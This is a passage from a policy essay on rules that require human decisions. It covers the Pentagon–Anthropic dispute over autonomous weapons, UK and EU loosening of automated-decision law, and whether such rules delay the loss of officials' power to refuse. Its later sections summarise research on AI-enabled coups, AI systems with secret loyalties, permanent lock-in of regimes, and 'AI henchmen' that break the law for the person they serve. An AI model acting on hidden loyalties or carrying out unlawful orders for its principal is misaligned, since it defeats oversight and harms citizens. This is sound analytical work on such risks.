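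Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using Claude, which made officials worry that it might try to restrict other uses. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused two days later. Amodei argued that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. As of April, the department was not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, so this part of the dispute was mainly about future uses.

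In response, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Defence contractors were to do no business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company and called the Pentagon's move "illegal and baseless", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the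 other designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. That ruling supports keeping Claude out of military systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The case for the Pentagon is that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its forces use lawful weapons, and that commanders need software they can rely on during a war. The case for Anthropic is that only the contract ruled out using Claude in autonomous weapons, since the directive permits them and Congress had not legislated on the military's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. Amodei's stated reason concerned reliability, however, so it weakens as models improve.

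### The June 2026 memorandum and the missing update

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The memorandum gives the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. It does not specify how much human judgement the new version must require, but it calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Having a person on the loop could satisfy that definition.

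The memorandum also aims to prevent suppliers from blocking military uses of their software. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. To the extent the law allows, they must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum would remove suppliers' power to refuse, which can have the same effect as a human veto even though their staff are not officials.

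No update to the 2023 version of the directive seems to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why, but the committees do not have to consent.

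The department is preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo dated 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by October 2027.

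### What Congress proposed

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Its text on autonomous weapons largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into statute. It would also:

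- require weapons to allow human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and a fail-safe for manual control;
- make the department keep records of the data and logic used to select targets;
- set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft does not ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to make maximum use of the technology. But it requires supervision and a way to intervene, which appears to mean that at least one person must be on the loop. The directive has no such requirement. If that reading is right, the draft could rule out weapons designed to select targets after losing radio contact, depending on the final wording and any exceptions. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check the weapons, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's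 funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version is much less detailed. It would leave the rules in the directive and order the department to extend them to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would fill a gap, because the directive covers only weapons. If software draws up a list of 200 targets and an officer approves it in a minute, a person has still formally selected the targets, so a missile fired at them counts as semi-autonomous. That officer has much the same role as a clerk who confirms a benefit cut without reading the file.

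The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before because of the war in Iran. House Republicans also arranged to attach the bill to a voting law that had stalled in the Senate. No agreed final text seems to have been made public by early December, so it is unclear whether either set of provisions will become law.

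### A directive, a statute and a contract term

The same sentence about human judgement would have a different legal force in each of these texts.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Statute | Supplier's contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The Defense Department | The department and the president | The department, when it uses that supplier's product |
| Who can change it | The department, or the president by order | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The two parties, by agreement |
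| Who can act on a breach | Superiors within the department | Congress, and courts in cases they can hear | The supplier |
| How the government can avoid it | Waive or rewrite it | Repeal it or use an exception | End the contract and buy elsewhere |

Where no statute forbids autonomous weapons, an "any lawful use" clause lets the military use a supplier's AI in them, subject to a directive that the department can change. A contract term that prohibits use in autonomous weapons is stricter, but it covers only one supplier, and a competitor may accept the Pentagon's wording.

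A rule that only superiors enforce can also be followed unevenly. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines for responsible AI. The directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to follow the department's responsible AI strategy, but the department's own staff check whether they do.

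The difference could also matter to a soldier who receives an order to use an unapproved weapon. American soldiers must obey lawful orders. If the order comes from a local commander, the soldier can point to the directive, which comes from a higher authority. That argument is much weaker if the secretary of defense gives the order, because the secretary can change the directive. A statute would give the soldier a legal ground to refuse in both cases.

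## How the UK and the EU have loosened the rules since 2024

In 2025 the UK rewrote its version of Article 22 of the GDPR to make most solely automated decisions lawful by default. Later that year the European Commission proposed a milder change to the EU's Article 22, which the member states have partly resisted. The EU also postponed the human-oversight duties in its AI Act before most of them had taken effect.

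### From a ban to a permission in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce on regulation, chaired by the Conservative politician Iain Duncan Smith, recommended abolishing Article 22. Most respondents to a public consultation opposed this, so ministers chose to rewrite the article instead. Their bill lapsed with the 2024 election, but the new Labour government introduced very similar changes that October, and these became law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026.

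| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Solely automated significant decisions are banned unless an exception applies | They are allowed if safeguards are in place |
| Ordinary personal data | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Almost any lawful ground for using the data |
| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | One of those exceptions, plus explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law plus substantial public interest |
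| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give a view and to contest, and written notice if a law authorised the decision | Information about the decision, a chance to give a view, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Meaning of "solely" | Not defined | No meaningful human involvement |

Suppose a council wants software to suspend a taxi driver's licence once the driver has a certain number of penalty points. Under the old article, the council would have needed a law that authorised the automated decision. Data protection law now lets the council rely on its ordinary licensing powers, as long as it tells the driver about the decision and offers a human review. A court might still hold that licensing law requires the council itself to decide. If the software also used the driver's eyesight records, the stricter rule for health data would apply.

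The change is smaller for public bodies than it appears in the table. The ICO had already accepted that, under the old exception, a general statutory power could authorise an automated decision if automation was a reasonable way to use that power. The largest agencies also had explicit permission. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it, and the Finance Act 2020 lets the tax authority use computers for many tasks that statutes had given to its officers. Companies gained more because they previously had to rely mostly on contract or consent.

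The stricter rule for sensitive data does not completely block the state either. A decision about a sickness benefit uses health data, but the 1998 Act could authorise it, and paying benefits correctly is probably a substantial public interest.

### When the police may review a decision afterwards

The 2025 Act made parallel changes for the police and other law enforcement bodies, whose data rules are in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Previously, these bodies could take a solely automated significant decision only if a law required or authorised it. The new sections 50A to 50D allow such decisions with safeguards, but a decision that uses sensitive data needs explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises it. Face matches count as sensitive data, so a decision based solely on live face recognition remains under the stricter rule.

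Section 50C lets the police withhold the usual safeguards for reasons that include protecting an investigation, preventing crime and safeguarding national security. They then don't have to tell the person about the decision or hear that person's side. Instead, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

Suppose software flags a car on a Friday night as belonging to a suspected drug courier, and patrols stop every flagged car without making their own assessment. The police may keep the flag secret if telling the driver would harm the investigation. An officer must review the flag, but if nobody qualified is on duty until Monday, the driver may have been stopped several times by then. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this review, whereas EU law gives police 24 hours to seek authorisation for an urgent live facial recognition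 search.

One advantage of this exemption over the ordinary rule is that the review takes place even if the person never complains. The government also argued, reasonably, that the old rule could warn suspects, because it required the police to notify people in writing of solely automated decisions. But the exemption also lets the police act before involving an officer, so an officer who disagrees can no longer prevent the measure from taking effect.

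### Letting ministers define meaningful involvement

Article 22D lets the secretary of state make regulations on when human involvement counts as meaningful, and section 50D does the same for policing. Ministers must consult the data protection regulator, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot amend them.

Ministers could use this power to strengthen the rule, for example by declaring that an official who approves penalties in batches is not meaningfully involved. They could also weaken it by declaring that checking a sample of cases is enough. The unchecked decisions would then no longer count as solely automated, and the people affected would lose their right to human intervention under Article 22C without any change to that article.

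Ministers can add requirements to the safeguards or rule out measures that fall short, but they cannot use this power to remove any of the four. They can still decide how many cases the safeguards cover.

### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the changes to the GDPR were meant to simplify compliance while leaving the core of the regulation intact.

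The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such a decision "may be" taken "only where" it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It also wanted the exception for contracts to apply even if a person could have taken the decision.

The first change is much weaker than the UK's reversal, which it resembles, because the same three exceptions would still have to justify every solely automated decision. The main risk was that courts, which usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, might have read a list of permissions more generously. The second change was more substantial. On a strict reading, automation is hardly ever "necessary" for a loan contract, because a bank can nearly always ask an employee to assess the loan.

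Neither change would have made it much easier for a state to automate penalties, because a state doing so relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which would have stayed the same.

### What member states and Parliament did with it

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree to the Commission's proposal. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which would have taken some data outside the GDPR.

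The Council of the EU's first compromise draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), came ten days later. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) welcomed it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone.

The second draft confirmed this. In the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Presidency (the member state that chairs the Council's meetings) wrote that it had considered the joint opinion when preparing the draft. On Article 22, it was responding to several governments, and it kept the prohibition with limited exceptions and the article's basis in individual rights.

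The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions but keeps the change to contracts. According to its preamble, a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could take it, but should choose the least intrusive method if several work equally well. The change would benefit lenders and online shops but would not affect the rule for public penalties.

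EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped the text at the end of June, and that some of these governments thought the compromise did not deregulate enough. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that the ambassadors' vote came off the agenda and the file passed to the Irish Presidency.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that Ireland had secured an agreement on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The disputes he describes concern cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. Article 22 seems to have been settled by then, probably in a form close to the May draft.

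Parliament has moved more slowly, but its first drafts went in the same direction as the Council's. In June, a draft report proposed stronger privacy protections than the Commission wanted (MLex, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*). Later that month, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Members presented it on 13 July (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026). They have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the EU's separate privacy rules for electronic communications, according to *Ranking* by noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

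Rudl reports that Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, as *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused after a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Negotiations with the Council cannot start until Parliament has a position, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

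The package does not directly cover Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which is the police version of the rule. But the May draft's preamble calls for adapting the directive soon after the GDPR changes take effect. Police rules could therefore loosen later, with less attention.

### Sixteen more months without the AI Act's oversight duties

The Commission proposed a separate omnibus for the AI Act at the same time. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The adopted text is the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

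The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as policing and public benefits will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to a timetable in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendments were to enter into force on 1 August 2026, one day before the original 2026 start date.

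For police forces and benefit agencies, the delay covers several duties that involve people:

- the design requirements for human oversight in Article 14, including the two-person check on biometric matches;
- the requirement of authorisation for certain searches of recorded footage (Article 26(10));
- a duty on authorities to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2));
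- a duty on public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a system, and to describe their human oversight (Article 27).

The wait may be much longer for systems already in use. The original Act applied to older high-risk systems only after a significant change in design, but gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. The Commission's proposal moved the cut-off for counting as an older system along with the start date. An agency that introduced fraud-scoring software in mid-2027 could then have until 2030 to comply, instead of having to comply from the first day of use as the original dates required.

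Despite the delay, the ban on live face recognition in public places is already in force, as are Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 11 of the police directive. But those two articles apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, while the AI Act's delayed duties would also cover software that advises an official. Before December 2027, an official who relies on a risk score has no right under the AI Act to the training and support the job requires.

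### The arguments for and against loosening

The Commission mainly argues that the package will save money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Commission put the savings at €5 billion by 2029. That total covers measures ranging from cookie banners to cyberattack reports, so it is weak evidence for changing Article 22. EDRi also objects that the Commission never carried out a proper impact assessment. Parliament has requested a substitute, but EDRi expects it to be limited in scope.

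A related argument for automation is that software can grant a benefit or a licence in seconds, while an applicant may wait weeks for an official to do so. This is a strong reason to automate favourable decisions but a weaker one to automate penalties, because people facing a penalty seldom want a faster decision. Of the UK and EU changes, only the UK's police rules distinguish between the two, by covering only adverse decisions.

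Supporters also want legal clarity, and they are right that companies could not be sure when automation was "necessary" for a contract. But rewriting Article 22 as a permission would have reopened a question that the CJEU had settled in SCHUFA. The UK made the law clearer by defining "solely", but made it less certain again by letting ministers change what the definition covers.

The most serious argument for loosening the rules is that human review often adds little, as the research on reviewers suggests. The UK's approach makes some sense on this view because it keeps the reviews that follow an objection, when the reviewer has something new to consider. But a government that relied on this argument should require authorities to show that their software makes fewer mistakes than their staff before they automate a decision, and the UK did not require this.

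Opponents object mainly to the change of default. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised the Commission for moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become normal in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. This warning somewhat overstates the effect of the Commission's text, which would have kept the three exceptions, but it fits the UK's reform much better.

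Business groups think the EU has done too little. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* calls the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in entirely the wrong direction, and *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports the same complaint from industry more widely. In December 2025, a month after proposing its own changes, the Commission renewed its finding that UK law protects personal data adequately, so a country can evidently replace the ban with a permission and still receive data freely from the EU.

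### Four ways to weaken a rule

Once automated decisions are permitted by default, a government that wants a machine to issue a new penalty no longer has to find or pass a law allowing it. Opponents lose the chance to fight such a law and instead need a new law to stop the machine. Bavaria's general clause on automated decisions has much the same effect, although the ban in Article 22 formally remains in place there.

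A government can also loosen a rule by applying it to fewer decisions. The UK's police rules used to cover any decision that significantly affected a person, but they now cover only decisions with a significant adverse effect. The ICO's draft guidance would exclude penalties that software adds under a fixed rule. This kind of change is hard to notice, because people affected by the excluded decisions are not told about a right they might have used.

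Moving human review to the appeal stage greatly reduces the number of officials needed. The authority that needed about 100 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of a million penalties would need only about six if it reviewed only objections and 6% of people objected, as with Dutch traffic fines. Those six could still cancel a penalty for someone who complains, but if they refused to work, the other 940,000 penalties would remain in force.

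Postponing a rule's start date is the easiest way to loosen it that governments can defend, because the text does not change. Supporters of the AI Act delay could point out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But during the delay, agencies buy systems and organise their staff without the oversight the rule will require. Compliance will therefore look more expensive as the new date approaches, and a second delay will be easier to justify.

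The EU has also moved much faster to delay the AI Act than to change Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed both omnibuses in November 2025. Parliament approved the delay seven months later, under pressure from the August deadline. The change to Article 22 has no such deadline and is still under negotiation after more than a year.

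## Whether human-decision rules can delay the loss of the human veto

Legislators wrote most human-decision rules to protect people from mistakes and unexplained decisions. That reason for the rules weakens as software becomes more accurate than officials. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI are concerned instead with officials' power to refuse orders, which matters because governments have always needed many people to carry them out.

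### Why governments have needed willing enforcers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and this limits the government in two ways. If it mistreats those forces, or the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Officers and soldiers can also refuse a particular order. AI weakens both limits by taking over the work. Leaders will want to use AI this way partly because AI systems, if they stay under control, do not take bribes or object out of personal conviction. Using these systems therefore benefits the public by reducing bribery, but also removes the protection that officers' objections provided.

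Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster loss of the human veto in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power today has to win over soldiers and officials, but in the future AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. They also warn of AI systems with secret loyalties, and of a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI. A human-decision rule mainly addresses AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. It would do little about secret loyalties if the person who signs the decision trusts the software.

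*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could in principle allow a regime to last for millions of years. Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors had other aims and subordinates lost faith, whereas advanced AI systems could store a regime's goals exactly and check one another for drift. The paper's claim is about what is possible and is not a forecast. But if the loss of the human veto could be permanent, delaying it by a few years is worth much more than spending the same few years on reform afterwards.

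An invented example shows how automation changes the arithmetic of refusal. Suppose a government has 80,000 police officers and needs 8,000 of them to break up a large peaceful protest by force. If only 5% are willing, it has 4,000 and must give up. If each officer can supervise 30 armed robots, it needs only about 270. The share of officers who must be willing falls from 10% to about 0.3%, and almost any government could find that many. (The example assumes that the government knows whom to pick and that officers decide independently. In practice both refusal and obedience spread.)

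States depend on people for tax revenue as well as enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil need their taxpayers less, and they expect something similar where AI generates most of the tax revenue. Such a state could keep every official the law requires and still have little reason to listen to its citizens.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while society becomes unstable. The criticism is fair for forecasts that reach decades ahead, but it matters less for the veto, because much administrative enforcement can be automated without further advances in AI.

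### Refusal and obedience on record

On 9 October 1989 at least 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig against East Germany's communist government, which had openly threatened to use firearms. About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting. According to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, the city's police chief suggested retreating because the crowd was so large. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, could not be reached by phone, so the acting secretary of the local party acted on his own authority and revoked the order to intervene. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m., and protests then spread across the country.

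The refusal came more from local commanders than from the men who would have had to shoot, and conscience was only part of the reason. DW, the German broadcaster, suggests that the security forces were overwhelmed by the numbers and had prepared for a violent crowd rather than a peaceful one. Machines might remove that kind of hesitation too, because a force with enough of them would not have been outnumbered, and software with standing instructions would not have needed to call Berlin for orders.

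In a more recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops and police to the National Assembly. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes how Yoon called Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, and told him to help arrest people, which Hong did not do. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki was ordered to drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens, but he responded passively. He later testified that the duty to obey applies only when the mission is to defend the nation and its people. The soldiers fired no shots at citizens. Lawmakers got into the building and voted against martial law within two and a half hours, and it ended about six hours after it began.

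Others obeyed their orders. Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* reports that the national police chief and his Seoul counterpart deployed about 300 officers around the Assembly's entrances. The court found that the national chief had known the orders were unlawful. His officers briefly let lawmakers in after protests, then sealed the grounds again.

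Obedience has also decided the outcome of mass protests. Soviet and East German forces crushed the East German uprising of 1953, and Chinese troops cleared the area around Tiananmen Square four months before the Leipzig march. Officials in the benefit scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan never refused collectively. On this record, large-scale refusal is rare and unreliable, but it has sometimes stopped a government at a decisive moment.

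### Four ways a rule could buy time

Nobody seems to have measured whether human-decision rules delay the loss of the human veto. The argument for each mechanism below is inferred from how particular rules have worked.

A rule can force an agency to keep trained staff. An authority that must properly review every penalty needs far more people than one that reviews only objections, and those people are harder to replace. A rule requiring one officer for each armed robot would keep the government in the earlier example dependent on 8,000 people. But keeping staff delays automation only while the machine cannot work without them. Where software already drafts every decision and an official approves it, the government can dismiss the officials and change a setting. Keeping them then delays automation only for as long as it takes to change the law, plus perhaps a few weeks if engineers have built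 the system so that no penalty can go out without an official's credentials.

An agency that retains its staff can also go back to doing the work manually. Michigan's unemployment agency cut about a third of its employees around the time it introduced MiDAS, which must have made it harder to return to manual investigations when the software failed.

The best-supported way for a human-decision rule to delay the loss of the human veto is to make its removal a public act. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their approval of deadly robots within a week because so many people had heard about the first vote. Opposition in a public consultation led the UK government to rewrite Article 22 instead of abolishing it. This does not always work. Bavaria's government presented its two sentences on automated decisions as clarifications, and the Pentagon may have rewritten its weapons directive without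 telling the public.

Courts can also delay the loss of the veto by cancelling decisions that break the rule, as they do with US tax penalties that lack a supervisor's signature, but they usually act late. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years before the government conceded in court that a debt was invalid. In South Korea, according to Just Security, the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon four months after he declared martial law, and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026. If the troops had carried out their orders, there might have been no independent court to remove or convict him.

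The prospect of a court case can influence officials before any court rules. An official who knows that an order is unlawful has an argument to give a superior and a reason to fear obeying, and South Korea's next police chief will know what happened to the previous one. This works only when the order goes to a person, because the threat of losing a career does not deter software.

Slowing procurement is the only one of the four mechanisms that would still help against a government willing to ignore the law, because such a government cannot use machines it has not yet bought. California's approval procedure for police equipment creates such a delay. But police can quickly repurpose equipment they already own, as they did with the robot in Dallas.

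### How long the rules have lasted

A rule can delay a determined government for about as long as the government needs to change it.

| Rule | How long it has lasted | How fast it can change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | About ten years before its first rewrite | 90 days, under the president's 2026 order | Defense secretary or president |
| Detroit's limits on face searches | Court can enforce them for four years, to mid-2028 | City can weaken them once that period ends | The city |
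| UK version of Article 22 | Nearly eight years | About 15 months from bill to commencement | Parliament |
| Human-oversight duties in the EU AI Act | Postponed before they began | About seven months from proposal to Parliament's approval | European Parliament and Council |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | More than eight years, still in force | Rewrite proposed in November 2025, Parliament still without a position in December 2026 | European Parliament and Council |
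| French ban on court decisions based on automated profiling | Since 1978, moved to a new article in 2018 | One ordinary statute | French parliament |
| Due process in the US Constitution | Since 1791 | 100 days for the fastest amendment after Congress proposed it, 202 years for the slowest | Two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states |

Any parliamentary majority could have repealed the French rule during its 48 years, but apparently none wanted to. A rule's age is therefore weak evidence of whether it would survive a government that wanted to repeal it, and the third column is a better guide. The EU figures show that the same institutions can postpone a duty quickly but may take much longer to rewrite a right. The GDPR took more than four years from proposal to adoption.

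Delaying the repeal of a human-decision rule is useful only if something, such as an election, can happen in the meantime. A British government can serve for five years, so one that spends 15 months repealing a rule still has most of its term to use the new powers. The Netherlands and Sweden require a general election between the two parliamentary votes needed to amend the constitution. If a human-decision rule had that protection, voters could remove a government before it finished repealing the rule.

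Constitutions are slow to change only where no single party can amend them. Hungary's governing party, which then held two thirds of parliament's seats, took about a month to amend the constitution in spring 2025. Courts can also withdraw a right they have derived from a constitution without an amendment. Under the *Mathews* test, for example, they could stop requiring human review if software became accurate enough.

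### Objections

Many reviewers check cases only as a formality, and the individual veto of someone who spends six seconds on a case is nearly worthless. But if no penalty can be issued until a reviewer acts, even reviewers who never read the files retain some collective veto, because they can refuse to work. The faster they work, though, the fewer of them the authority needs and the easier they are to replace. A human-decision rule therefore has to require enough time per case to preserve this collective veto, and almost none does.

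A harder objection to answer is that a government planning serious abuse will repeal the rule or ignore it. In both 1952 and 2024, South Korea's constitution let the National Assembly demand an end to martial law. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that the president ignored the Assembly's resolution in 1952. In 2024, soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, some actively resisted, and the resolution took effect. The legal safeguard depended on people's willingness to treat it as binding.

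A rule against using enforcement machines without human approval may fail when it is most needed, if the machines are already in place and can work without people. A rule that keeps the government from acquiring such machines is stronger, because breaking it takes months of purchasing, installation and testing, during which officials, suppliers and journalists can notice. A determined government with a secure majority could still acquire them lawfully, and a rule would delay it by a year or two at most unless the constitution protects the rule.

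Officials can also refuse to enforce just laws. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock that was under a federal court order to admit them. President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in army paratroopers. The refusal failed because the president could find other people to enforce the order, which is usually possible when an order has broad support. But for decades, sheriffs and juries across the American South declined to enforce laws that protected black citizens, and nobody overruled most of them. Software that applied those laws evenly would have been an improvement. Anyone who defends the collective veto has to accept some injustice of this kind in exchange for protection against something worse, and people who expect to suffer the injustice may reasonably value that protection less.

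Finally, rivals may automate first. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push governments towards AI in defence and administration. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, raise the same doubt about banning governments from using AI agents (systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert). A ban would also deny citizens better public services, and it might leave the government unable to supervise private AI systems if only other AI systems can keep up with them.

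This objection is strong against requiring a person to approve every shot at an incoming missile, but weak against requiring a person to approve a fine. A ten-minute review adds about €6 to the cost of a penalty, and slower traffic fines would not cause a country to lose a war. A sensible rule would therefore separate defence against foreign forces from enforcement at home. Because a government can turn military machines on its own population, the rule would have to depend on who the target is, not on the type of equipment.

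### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to preserve the refusal of illegal orders by building it into AI agents. They distinguish "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when getting caught would hurt the person they serve, from law-following AI, which is loyal to that person but refuses to break the law. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. Current models can read and reason about statutes with some reliability, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that future AI agents could track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents and would bar them from certain government jobs unless they are demonstrably law-following, much as a criminal record can bar a person.

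In one example, a prisoner will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might get nothing, because the agent is not a "person" under that law and the state may be immune. Replacing the official with an AI agent would remove the remedy and one of the main reasons officials have to behave well.

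The benefit scandals and the two refusals give some idea of how law-following AI would compare with people. Income averaging had no basis in Australian law, so a law-following system would have had grounds to refuse to raise the first Robodebt debt and every later one. No official refused all of them. The system would probably also have refused to help block South Korea's National Assembly. But it would have demanded full repayment from Dutch parents, because the courts then read the statute that way. In Leipzig, it would have had little reason to refuse to disperse the march, since East German law did not allow unapproved demonstrations. These are guesses about systems that did not exist, but they follow from the definition of law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders more consistently than people do and does not refuse legal ones.

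O'Keefe and colleagues accept this limit, noting that many immoral acts are legal and some are legally required. They prefer the law to a developer's ethical views because it is a more legitimate standard for overriding a user's wishes. That is a good argument in a functioning democracy, but a ruler who controls the legislature can make almost any order lawful, and the machines will then carry it out.

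They also stress that AI agents will not follow the law by default. Current training methods give no strong guarantee that a model will do what its developers intend, and a model that reliably does what its principal intends will break the law if the principal wants it to. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility. The legal side looks easier, since legal systems already impose duties on some bodies that are not legal persons. On the technical side, it is much harder to show that a model will refuse a real unlawful order than to show that it refuses one in a test. The idea has nonetheless attracted wider interest, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI systems as a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

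A model's duty to refuse is also vulnerable to updates. Whoever controls the model's training or instructions could remove that duty from every copy in a day, whereas replacing 8,000 reluctant officers takes a long time. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each change would help, but people would have to staff them. In the United States, a supplier that trained its model to refuse unlawful military orders might also conflict with President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which aims to stop companies from blocking the use of AI systems that American forces depend on.

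Law-following AI and rules requiring human decisions fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to use both. Law-following AI would help most with routine illegality in very large numbers of cases, where human reviewers perform badly. People are needed to refuse orders that are lawful but terrible. This suggests letting AI do most of the checking while the law requires a substantial number of people to approve arrests, the use of force and severe penalties.

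### What would show a delay

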